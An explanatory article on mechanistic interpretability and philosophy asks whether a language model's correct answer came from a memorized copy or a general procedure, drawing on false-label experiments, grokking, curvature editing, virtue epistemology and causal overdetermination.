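# Which internal mechanism produced a particular correct answer in a language model

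## What is being asked about a correct answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the network's billions of parameters, or weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Nobody writes down how the model should answer any particular question, so when it answers correctly, we still have to find out what inside the network produced the answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, has developed tools that can help, though mostly to explain how models handle whole classes of problems.

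In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would probably recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But the training text may have contained nearly the same sentence, and a model that had stored it could output "Austin" without first identifying Texas. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a plain-language account of the same research, raises the same doubt about arithmetic: a correct answer of 95 to 36+59 could come from a memorized addition table or from the longhand method that children learn in school.

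There are three different things one might want to know here.

The question "Can the model do questions of this kind?" is about competence, a stable disposition to succeed at a kind of task under suitable conditions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they spend most of the paper defining "tried" precisely for a network. For two-digit addition, the test items are pairs (x, y), and success is outputting x + y. Their subject is general ability, such as Jian's ability to hit a home run, rather than ability on a particular occasion, such as Jian hitting one on the next pitch.

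*Would the model answer variants of this question correctly?* A variant might replace Dallas with Houston or Oakland, or reword the sentence. This question is narrower than asking about competence, since a model could answer reliably about Texas but not about American geography in general.

*What produced this answer?* Here the subject is a single event, one run of the network on one input.

Suppose a model names the right state capital for a thousand American towns, some so obscure that no training text ever put them in such a sentence, and answers the Dallas question correctly under every rewording. That is very good evidence that it has a general two-step procedure. But it may also have a stored copy of the Dallas sentence, and it would answer "Austin" whether the procedure, the copy, or both produced the answer. The obscure towns are a good test of the procedure because the model has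 no stored copies for them, but for the same reason they can't show which mechanism it uses when it does have one.

Failure on the variants would not show which mechanism produced the answer either. A model that gets Dallas right and Lubbock wrong may lack the fact that Lubbock is in Texas. It could still have reached Austin by first identifying Texas as the state Dallas is in.

Interpretability researchers have long studied both single cases and general abilities, but usually in separate projects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces one line of work to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and another to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems. The first produced many techniques for finding which parts of an input influenced the output. The second looked for internal mechanisms and became known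 as "mechanistic interpretability". Asking what produced "Austin" means looking for an internal mechanism, as in the second line of work, but for a single decision, as in the first.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the prompt, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding.

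*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. The layers run in order (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96), and each one reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Information that a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, for instance by adding its negative.

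A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"). The attention part contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. The MLP works within each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector by adding something to the stream. In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts the next word from the vector at the final token, "is". Any information about "Dallas" that affects the prediction must therefore reach that position through attention heads.

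After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Austin" scores 12 and the next-highest token scores 10, the logit margin is 2, and "Austin" is about 7.4 (*e* squared) times as probable. A sampling procedure then picks either the most probable token every time or a random one according to the probabilities. The model appends the token to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

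Harding and Sharadin treat the sampling procedure as a background condition, not as part of the model. This choice matters slightly for single answers, because if "Austin" had a probability of only 20 percent and was sampled anyway, the random draw partly explains the answer, whatever the network did.

Every layer adds to one running sum, so two quite different parts of the network can both raise the score of "Austin". The output word depends only on the total.

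### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

A mechanism is the chain of causes inside the network that leads from an input to an output. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out a mechanism: certain attention heads, neurons or features, together with their connections. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas, and it need not coincide with any single neuron.)

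*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) sorts circuits by how well they perform on inputs absent from training. A memorizing circuit stores something specific to the training inputs, so it gives the right output only for those. A generalizing circuit applies a rule or procedure that also gives the right output for unseen inputs of the same kind.

A generalizing circuit also relies on memory. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studies two-step questions, for which the memorizing circuit stores both the basic facts and the inferred ones in the weights. Such a circuit would store "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" as a separate fact, alongside "Dallas is in Texas". A generalizing circuit stores the basic facts but not the inferred one, which it works out by combining them when the question arrives.

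Varma and colleagues also built a simulation simple enough to work through by hand. It has two tables of answers. Both are right on every training question. On test questions, which training left out, the generalizing table is right and the memorizing table gives a confident wrong answer. Each table contributes 1 to the answer it favours and 0 to the rest, and the output adds them up with weights:

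logit of an answer = *w*<sub>G</sub> × (generalizing table) + *w*<sub>M</sub> × (memorizing table)

In an illustrative case, the simulated network gives its general mechanism a weight of 3 and its memorizing table a weight of 2. On test questions the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one 2, so the network gets them all right, and anyone examining it would correctly conclude that it has the general ability. On a training question the right answer scores 5, with 2 of those points coming from the table. Weights of 4 and 1 would also give 5. The two networks behave identically on the training question, but the table contributes 2 points in the first and 1 in the second.

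In this toy example, someone with access to the logits could recover the weights from the test questions, where the margin is 1 in the first network and 3 in the second. This works only because the memorizing table is just as active on questions it was not trained on. A stored copy that was inactive on unfamiliar input would not affect these margins.

The generalizing table in the simulation is also a lookup table, which the researchers filled in with the right answers to the test questions. It counts as generalizing in the simulation because of its performance on those questions, which is little evidence of how a real network would get them right.

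Real circuits often fall somewhere between the two descriptions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models do basic arithmetic using a sparse set of important neurons that implement simple rules of thumb. For example, a neuron might activate when a number in the problem falls within a certain range. Together these rules account for most of the models' accuracy, and the paper calls the combination a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. Such a circuit can solve many sums that were not in the training data and still fail on others. Memorizing and generalizing are best thought of as two ends of a spectrum, and a single network can do both. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that models kept their general computations after memorizing noisy data.

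Without examining a model's circuits, seeing it reproduce a training example is not enough to show whether it memorized the answer or computed it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that such reproduction does not prove memorization, because a model asked to add two numbers can give the answer without having seen the equation. Their example is a training item that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer, which a model that can do the arithmetic could produce without having stored it.

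They address this by estimating the fewest bits needed to encode the example using a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data, and then how many fewer are needed when the trained model is also available. They call this saving unintended memorization. If the reference model can already compute the power of 2, the saving is small, and little of the example counts as memorized.

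This measures how much information the weights contain about a single example, excluding whatever the general patterns could have supplied. It doesn't show how the model produced the answer, because a model could store a lot of information about an example and still compute the answer when asked.

### Why it matters

The most practical reason to ask is to predict whether a model will still answer correctly when the question changes. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares language models on well-known riddles and on altered versions to which the familiar answer no longer applies. The experimenters measured memorization by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle's words and scoring how closely its continuation matched the original. An increase of one standard deviation in this score went with 43 percent higher odds of a correct answer on the original riddle and 24 percent lower odds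 on the altered one. A model that can recite a riddle may not have used a stored answer to solve it, and these figures are averages over many trials, so they can't show how any one riddle was solved. But they are what one would expect if some of the correct answers to the originals came from memory and the same memory caused errors on the altered versions.

A recalled answer and a computed answer get the same mark on a benchmark. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score never directly measures capability, and that treating it as evidence first requires a theory of what being capable at the task means. Someone who uses a mathematics score to predict performance on new problems is assuming that whatever produced the right answers will be available for those problems too.

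For interpreting benchmark results, writing fresh questions is often better than studying how the model answered the old ones. If a model does well on problems that cannot have been in its training data, few people will care how it solved the earlier ones. Fresh questions help less when someone has to decide how far to rely on one particular output, such as a proof or a diagnosis. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) calls the ability to tell recall from creation a prerequisite for knowing when to trust a model's output. Recall is sometimes preferable, since a user who asks for a date or a quotation wants it reproduced faithfully.

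There is also a philosophical reason to ask how a model produced a correct answer, since this can affect whether the answer amounts to knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. One defines knowledge as true belief that fits with the rest of what the model believes. This can be tested by asking about related facts and looking for contradictions, without examining how the model produced the answer. The virtue definition, taken from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, requires the belief to be true *because* of a process that aims at truth, so whether the answer counts as knowledge depends on how it was produced.

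Zagzebski describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the right man goes to jail, but not because of the judge's good work. Fierro and colleagues regard how to test a language model for the virtue kind of knowledge as an open question. They suggest tracing answers to training data, or finding internal differences between recalling a fact and guessing it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, also applies the philosophical literature on luck to language models. Theories of credit aim to distinguish success due to competence from lucky success.

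Several methods offer evidence about what produced a single answer. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples the answer depended on. In activation patching, researchers replace an internal activation from one run with the activation from another and measure how the output changes. An attribution graph maps which features contributed to which others and to the output for one prompt. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from the model's activations, such as whether the model is recalling or computing. Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether the mechanism that usually produces a given kind of answer ran this time.

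## How memorizing and generalizing circuits coexist in one network

A network that can add and has also stored the sum 3012 + 2473 = 5485 will output 5485 whichever mechanism runs. Researchers tell the two mechanisms apart by putting false answers into the training data, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. No correct procedure for addition gives 7143, so a network that outputs it must have stored something specific to that item. If 5485 also appears inside the network during the same run, the adding mechanism was probably active too. Testing the network on sums that were not in the training data shows whether it can add in general.

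Much of the evidence on how memorizing and generalizing circuits coexist comes from experiments like this. The networks are usually small, and researchers train them from scratch so that they know exactly which labels (the answers supplied in training) are false.

### A correct sum underneath a false one

*Reason to Rote* studies small transformers trained on two tasks. One was to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999, with 40,000 sums for training and 10,000 for testing. The other was to answer questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text included the facts that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the network could work out the answer, Helen, through Drew. Drew is the "bridge entity", as Texas is in the Dallas question. The researchers made 5 percent of the training answers false. In the false sums every digit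 was wrong, so that correct addition could not supply even part of the answer.

By step 4,000 of training, the addition network got nearly all the mislabelled sums right, although its training data contained only false answers to them. After step 5,000, the false answers began to replace the correct ones. By the end, the network could reproduce the false labels and still add unseen numbers, both almost perfectly.

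The network might skip addition whenever a sum had a stored answer, or it might add every time and then overwrite the result. To find out which, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final unembedding step to the residual stream after an earlier layer and so shows which token the network would predict if the computation stopped there. They looked at the first digit of the answer in a network with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. After layer 2, the top prediction was the correct digit for about 50 percent of the mislabelled sums and the false digit for about 10 percent. After layer 3, the figures were about 0 and 100 percent.

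Fifty percent is well above chance, since always guessing the most common first digit would be right for about 22 percent of such sums. So the network was still adding, at least for many of the sums whose answers it had memorized, and then replacing the result in the last layer. When the researchers typed in the correct first digit after a memorized sum, the network also completed the rest of the correct answer.

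The two-step questions gave a weaker version of the same result. A probe recovered the correct person from layer 5 for more than 30 percent of the mislabelled questions, against 5 percent by chance. The researchers also trained a larger network from scratch on the sums, using the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. This larger network also computed the correct sum in early layers and overwrote it later.

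These results don't show that the memorizing mechanism needs the general one, since the two could run in parallel, with the stored answer determining the output. The researchers therefore extracted a circuit for each and found that the circuit for unseen questions lay largely inside the circuit for memorized ones. But two computations can pass through the same components without depending on each other's results, so the researchers also removed the bridge entity. They trained probes to detect Drew in the residual stream, erased the directions the probes relied on, and ran the rest of the network on the edited vector.

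Erasing the bridge entity, such as Drew in "crush of the mentor of Adam", made the memorized false answers substantially less probable, especially when the researchers erased it at layer 2. A network that simply looked up the whole phrase and retrieved a false name would not need the bridge entity. The erasure did more damage to correct answers on unseen questions, which suggests that the memorized answers drew on the bridge entity along with other cues. Disabling any of the main attention heads had a similar effect on the two-step questions, greatly damaging the general mechanism and the memorized answers less.

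For addition, the researchers saw some of the change in single neurons. One memorized item was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true sum is 7564). Before the network memorized it, the neuron that mattered most was active for sums between 2000 and 4000 and between 7000 and 9000, a rule of thumb like those Nikankin and colleagues found in larger models. The true sum falls in the second range, and the neuron's activation on this item was 2.07. After memorization it was 0.18, while the neuron's response to other sums was noisier but had much the same shape. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the finished network, it mostly stopped giving the false answers, and ordinary addition was only slightly affected.

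Part of what the network had stored was a small exception within the addition procedure, and this exception depended on most of the procedure running as usual. It would therefore be misleading to say that a stored copy, rather than the addition procedure, produced 6108.

### Two mechanisms in the same neurons

If a network stores exceptions by adjusting neurons it already uses, it may not be possible to separate its parts into a memorizing group and a generalizing group. Liu and Lu (2026) tested this in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* using addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with false labels on up to 80 percent of the training pairs.

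Each hidden neuron in such a network has three lists of 113 numbers. One (*u*) sets how it responds to each possible first number *a*, another (*v*) does the same for the second number *b*, and the third (*w*) sets how much it adds to the score of each possible answer *c*. Leaving out a constant for each answer, the score is a sum over neurons:

logit of *c* = Σ *w*(*c*) × φ(*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))

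Here φ is the activation function. Liu and Lu mostly used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Mathematicians have an exact solution to modular addition for a network that squares its input instead. In this solution, all three lists are waves of the same frequency. Squaring the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* produces, among other terms, a wave in *a* + *b*. Multiplying this by the output wave in *c* gives a term that is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* on the clock. If the phases (starting points) of the first two waves add up to the phase of the third, these peaks line up across neurons and the unwanted terms cancel out.

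No such solution is known for ReLU, but Liu and Lu suspected that their networks had learned something close to it, obscured by their memorization of the false labels. For each neuron, they used a Fourier transform to break the list *w* into waves of different frequencies and found the strongest one. They kept only that frequency in *w*, *u* and *v*, then rebuilt the network from the filtered neurons.

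Even with 80 percent false labels, the rebuilt network could answer unseen sums almost perfectly, while the original network could not, although its weights already contained the same waves. A second network built from the discarded frequencies kept much of the original's ability to reproduce the false labels but did poorly on unseen sums. The phases in the filtered neurons also roughly followed the rule from the exact solution.

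Liu and Lu then tried sorting whole neurons. They ranked the neurons by how wave-like each one was or by how much it could affect the output, and kept whichever top-ranked group did best on a separate set of correctly labelled sums. This helped, mainly when there were few false labels, but far less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons afterwards still didn't match filtering the whole network. The general rule was spread across neurons that also helped to store the false labels, so many neurons can't be clearly assigned to one mechanism.

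The filter has limits as a way to attribute a single answer to one mechanism. Using it requires knowing in advance what kind of solution to look for. It also improves accuracy in networks trained without false labels, so the filtered network performs better than the rule did in its original setting. Because φ is not linear, the outputs of the two rebuilt networks do not add up to the output of the original, so running both on a particular sum does not show how much each mechanism contributed to the original score.

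Some evidence suggests that the approach extends to transformers. Liu and Lu trained one on modular addition with false labels, then kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its unembedding. Accuracy on unseen sums rose from 76.8 to 87.8 percent, while accuracy at reproducing the false labels fell from 100 to 36.8 percent.

Their two-layer networks learned in a different order from those in *Reason to Rote*. They fitted the training data first, false labels slightly ahead of true ones, and became good at unseen sums only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a small transformer trained on correctly labelled modular addition, and devised two measures to separate the contributions of memorization and the general rule. They had already found that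 the finished network's general rule used only a few frequencies. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only those frequencies in the logits and measured the error. For the *excluded loss*, they removed those frequencies and measured the error on the training examples, which shows how well the network does without the general rule. For a long stretch of training, the ordinary error on both training and test sums hardly changed, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, because the general rule was taking over sums that the network had already been getting right from memory.

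### Competition during training

In grokking, both mechanisms exist for a time and the balance shifts between them. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found that the balance in their network depended mainly on how fast the network learned each mechanism. Limited storage could also favor generalization, since a network that can't memorize everything has to find a rule, but it was not the main factor in theirs.

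One study examined in-context learning, in which a model picks up what it needs from the prompt without any change to its weights. The network was given a prompt containing 100 items, each with one of two labels, and then had to label one of those items again. It could find the item earlier in the prompt and copy its label, or, because all the items came from a fixed collection, it could memorize every label during training. Both methods gave the correct answer on every training prompt. The researchers therefore measured copying with new items that the network could not have memorized, and measured memorization with familiar items that did not appear earlier in the prompt.

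Nguyen and Reddy modelled the two routes as independent circuits whose scores add up. An attention head does the copying and an MLP does the memorizing:

probability of label +1 = σ(*z*<sub>MLP</sub> + *z*<sub>attention</sub>)

The memorizing and copying circuits affect each other indirectly. Training changes weights only in proportion to the remaining error, so whichever circuit gets the answers right first leaves little error for the other to learn from. With small collections, the MLP memorized everything before copying developed. Above roughly 10,000 items, copying developed first, and memorization then slowed sharply without necessarily stopping. If the researchers also applied a steady penalty to the size of the attention weights, the network slowly memorized the collection and lost the ability to copy.

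Nguyen and Reddy checked the model's predictions against the original transformer. For example, the model predicted that the threshold would grow with prompt length raised to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of about 1.41. This is good support for treating the circuits as independent in that network. It doesn't apply to the networks in *Reason to Rote*, where removing an intermediate result of the general mechanism damaged the memorized answers.

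Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the competing circuits in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. To predict the next state, the network could look back at what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Or it could work out which of the training chains had produced the sequence and use that chain's transition probabilities, which it had stored in its weights. (The second mechanism can handle new sequences if they come from a familiar chain, so it memorizes chains and not particular sequences.)

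In the first layer, both circuits attended to the previous state. In the second, the general circuit attended to matching states, while the memorizing circuit averaged over the whole sequence to summarize which chain the sequence came from. When the researchers swapped in the summary from a different chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them without forming the general circuit. To test whether learning speed set this threshold, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit alone, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Capacity seemed to matter only at around 7,000 chains, above which they expect the network never to switch to memorization. Between these two numbers, the general circuit formed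 first and the memorizing circuit eventually took over. A network can therefore keep giving good predictions on familiar chains while the mechanism behind them changes.

These networks could all do well on new inputs without memorizing, but a language model has to memorize some things, such as the capital of France, that no rule would supply. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes a task that requires both memorizing and generalizing. Each input is a long list of random numbers. Most labels follow a hidden rule, and the rest, the "facts", are set by coin flip, so the learner can only memorize them. The learner succeeds if it applies the rule to new inputs and also recalls the facts.

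They analyzed a simple learner that labels an input by comparing it with every training input. If ρ is the similarity of two inputs, one version of the comparison is

*K*(ρ) = μ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>ρ + μ<sub>★</sub><sup>2</sup>ρ<sup>2</sup>

The learner uses the first term for the rule and the second for the facts. Two different random inputs have a similarity close to 0. If it is 0.01, its square is only 0.0001, so the second term almost vanishes on a new input. But a training input has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the second term has its full effect when that input appears again. The learner's memory therefore contributes much more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, whereas the memorizing table in Varma and colleagues' simulation was equally active on both.

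A learner with only the first term could not both store the facts and apply the rule well. Farné and colleagues found that adding a suitable second term let it store nearly all the facts and still apply the rule well. The right balance depended on the relative sizes of the two terms.

### Separating memorization in the weights of larger models

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to remove memorized passages from large language models. The method doesn't need a list of false labels, which these models don't come with, or enough knowledge of their general mechanisms to filter for them, which nobody has. It relies on curvature, which is high in a given direction if the model's error rises steeply when its weights change slightly in that direction. A memorized passage depends on directions that few other texts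 use, so those directions look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts use keep a moderate curvature. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove memorized passages and leave shared mechanisms in place.

They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly when given 64 tokens of it. In one layer, the flatter half of the directions responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. Removing flat directions greatly reduced the model's recitation of memorized passages, including ones the researchers had not targeted.

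The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still answer when the prompt supplied the fact, and its logical reasoning did not get worse. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialized directions whether or not the model has memorized a particular sum. So if a model can no longer do a sum after this edit, that is weak evidence that it had been recalling the answer. The method was also designed to describe aggregate behaviour over many examples.

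Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They trained an image classifier on data in which a known 10 percent of the labels were false, and calculated each layer's curvature exactly, where the earlier work had approximated it. When they kept only the most curved directions, the classifier began to ignore the false labels and gave the true label for some of the mislabelled images. It still had some of what it needed to classify those images correctly despite memorizing the false labels, much as the correct sums had survived in *Reason to Rote*.

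How well this worked depended on the layer. In another experiment, the researchers made a classifier memorize images of pure noise. Editing the first layer kept accuracy on real images near its maximum while reducing recognition of the noise images to below 30 percent, but editing the last layer could not separate the two at all. The results also depended on which examples the researchers used to calculate curvature. Across the whole false-label network, correctly labelled examples gave a clear separation, which broke down when mislabelled examples were included. The best results therefore required knowing beforehand which labels were false.

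Bernstein and colleagues found something similar in a small transformer that had memorized its training tasks and lost much of its ability to learn new ones from the prompt. Removing flat directions from an MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance but somewhat reduced performance on the memorized tasks. The same edit to an attention layer only reduced performance. This fits Nguyen and Reddy's account, in which the MLP handles memorization and the attention head handles in-context learning.

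### When the label is correct

False labels are useful because the stored answer differs from the computed one, and a correct label removes that difference. Suppose the network had instead trained on the right answer to 3012 + 2473. The logit lens might then show a 5 after both layer 2 and layer 3, without the change from 5 to 7 that revealed the stored answer in the mislabelled case. The last layer may have only passed on the computed sum, or it may also have added a stored 5 that would have been enough on its own, making the answer overdetermined.

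The same situation arises in the Rules-and-Facts model. Its facts are labeled by coin flips, so half of them happen to agree with the rule. The training data doesn't mark which labels came from the rule, and a correct output on a fact that agrees with the rule is not evidence that the learner stored that fact.

A network may not store correct answers the way it stores false ones. A false label keeps producing error until the network memorizes it, while a correct label produces very little error if the general mechanism already predicts it. This is why memorization slowed so much in Nguyen and Reddy's network once copying had developed. A language model may therefore hold far fewer stored copies of answers it can work out than these experiments suggest. But if it memorized an answer before it learned the general procedure, as happens in grokking, the copy may still be there.

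The excluded loss works on correctly labelled examples, but only because Nanda and colleagues had already identified the exact frequencies that the general rule used. For a question like the one about Dallas, nobody has described the general mechanism completely enough to subtract it.

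## What it takes to credit an answer to one mechanism

A person can have an ability and still get something right for another reason. Virtue epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge, build their theories around this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, many of them hold that knowing something means believing the truth because of one's intellectual virtues. For some, these virtues include ordinary faculties such as eyesight and memory.

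### Success because of competence

Ernest Sosa, who pioneered the approach, evaluates beliefs the way one might evaluate an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer shoots an arrow that would normally hit the bullseye. A gust of wind blows it off course, but a second gust happens to blow it back, and it hits. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit thanks to the second gust.

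The archer's skill still made a difference, because if she had aimed badly, the same two gusts would probably have carried the arrow somewhere else. So a success can depend on a competence without being apt, and showing that dependence is not enough to credit the success to the competence.

*Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* describes how Sosa divides a competence into a seat (the skill itself), a shape (being awake and sober, say) and a situation (such as good light). A sharp-eyed driver in thick fog has the skill but is in the wrong situation to use it.

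An archer's shot can be apt, meaning that it hit the target because she shot well, even if she could easily have missed. Perhaps someone almost drugged her before the competition, or a strong wind died down just in time. Similarly, a model may have produced a correct answer through its competence even if a typo in the prompt would have made it fail.

Not everyone accepts that such successes amount to knowledge. In one thought experiment, Henry looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and correctly believes that it is a barn. Duncan Pritchard objects that Henry obviously doesn't know this, yet Sosa's theory implies that he does, because his eyesight explains why he is right. Some philosophers reply that Henry's belief isn't apt, and others that he does know.

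These cases depend on what "because" means, which Greco (2004) tries to explain in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*. He starts from how people talk about causes in general. Someone who says that a fire started because of sparks means that the sparks are an especially important, or salient, part of the causal explanation, even though the fire also needed fuel and oxygen.

Salience depends partly on what is abnormal. Sparks explain a fire in most buildings, but not in a welding shop, where sparks are normal. Salience also depends on people's interests, as when a mechanic blames a smoking engine on the part that needs replacing. Greco thinks that when a person believes something true, their abilities are salient by default, because people rely on each other for information. But something abnormal can override this default. If Smith reads the correct time from a watch that stopped exactly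 twelve hours earlier, the coincidence explains why he is right, even though he read the watch correctly.

Greco compares two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In the first, he runs to the wall, leaps and catches the ball. In the second, he trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. Griffey has the same ability and catches the ball both times, but he deserves credit only for the first catch.

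In another of his cases, Charlie has excellent reasons to believe that he will make his connection in Chicago, but he ignores them and believes it only because he longs to see his fiancée. The ability to reason well plays no part in his belief, whereas the archer used her skill but also needed luck. So a success comes about because of a competence only if the agent has the competence, uses it on that occasion, and its use explains the success.

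A language model could fall short in either way. It might have a general procedure for finding state capitals that stays inactive when the prompt mentions Dallas, as Charlie's good reasons did. Or the procedure might run and produce "Austin" in an early layer, and a later layer might then replace that result with a stored "Austin". The small networks in *Reason to Rote* replaced correct sums with false ones in a similar way.

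### How much of the explanation is enough?

Jennifer Lackey's objection to credit theories concerns how large a part ability must play. In her example, Morris arrives at Chicago's train station and asks a passerby for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby, who knows the city well, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now seems to know where the tower is, but he is right mainly because the passerby knew.

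If credit requires Morris's own abilities to be the most salient part of the explanation of his true belief, he gets none, and the theory wrongly implies that he doesn't know. If a smaller contribution is enough, Morris gets credit, but it is hard to deny credit to Smith, whose ability to read a watch also contributed to his true belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Sosa gives Morris partial credit, as a quarterback gets partial credit for a touchdown pass that also depended on his teammates. Greco responds that several people can earn credit for a shared success, as long as their abilities were appropriately involved. He later treated knowledge from testimony as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows where the tower is. He also distinguishes credit as attributability from credit as praise, so a true belief can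 be attributable to Morris even if he doesn't deserve praise for it.

In *Knowledge and credit* (2009), Lackey argues that none of these replies succeeds. Sosa's and Greco's replies make credit easier to earn, so Sosa and Greco need another reason to withhold it from Smith. "Appropriately involved" doesn't supply one until someone explains what counts as appropriate. In 2012 Greco stopped trying to specify how large a part ability must play. He proposed instead that ability must contribute in a way that would regularly meet people's needs for information, which reading a stopped watch would not. *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience* (2018) also argues that his earlier account, based on salience, was inadequate.

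The same difficulty comes up inside a network. Crediting only the circuit that contributed most would exclude one that supplied 49 percent of the score for "Austin" if another supplied 51 percent, while crediting any contribution would include every neuron that raised the score even slightly.

Virtue epistemology also leaves some of the question open, because it mostly contrasts ability with luck, and memory is an ability too. A model that recalls "Austin" and a model that works it out both succeed through ability, so the contrast with luck does not distinguish them. Salience could be used to choose between the two explanations, but the answer would change with people's interests. For example, someone investigating copyright would emphasize the stored copy, while someone predicting performance on new questions would emphasize the general procedure.

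Brogaard argues in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* that knowledge requires a kind of responsibility that goes well beyond being a cause of one's true belief. Even if she is right about people, a circuit is not an agent, so crediting it with an answer can only mean that it caused the answer in the right way. This requires an account of causation that does not depend on anyone's interests.

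### Two routes to one answer

The simplest causal test is to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces most causal work on neural networks to a theory the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. On this theory, event E causally depends on event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Researchers can test this directly in a network by disabling a component and running the same prompt again.

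In an invented example, a network has two routes to the correct answer. A memorizing route adds 4 to the answer's logit, and a generalizing route, which applies a rule, adds 3. The nearest rival answer has a logit of 2, which neither route affects.

| Active routes | Correct answer's logit | Margin over the rival | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 5 | Correct |
| Rule only | 3 | 1 | Correct |
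| Memory only | 4 | 2 | Correct |
| Neither | 0 | −2 | Wrong |

The network would still answer correctly if it lost either memory or the rule, but it would answer wrongly if it lost both. By Lewis's test, the correct answer therefore depends on neither route. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it.

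Greco's definition also has trouble here, because it requires the ability to be "an important necessary part" of the causes, and neither route is necessary. He could reply that he is crediting a person's cognitive character as a whole, and that the two routes together are necessary. That reply would credit the network with the answer, but not either of its mechanisms.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of causation that can handle such cases. They describe a situation with variables and equations that link them. In this example, one variable records whether memory is active, another records whether the rule is active, and an equation makes the answer correct if at least one is. A factor can be a cause if removing it would change the outcome under suitable circumstances, even if removing it would have changed nothing in the actual ones. A cause must also have no unnecessary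 parts.

The versions of the definition differ in which circumstances they allow. The earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, let one set other variables to values they did not actually have, with some restrictions. To test whether memory is a cause, one can therefore switch the rule off. The answer is then correct with memory and wrong without it, so memory is a cause. By the same reasoning, the rule is also a cause.

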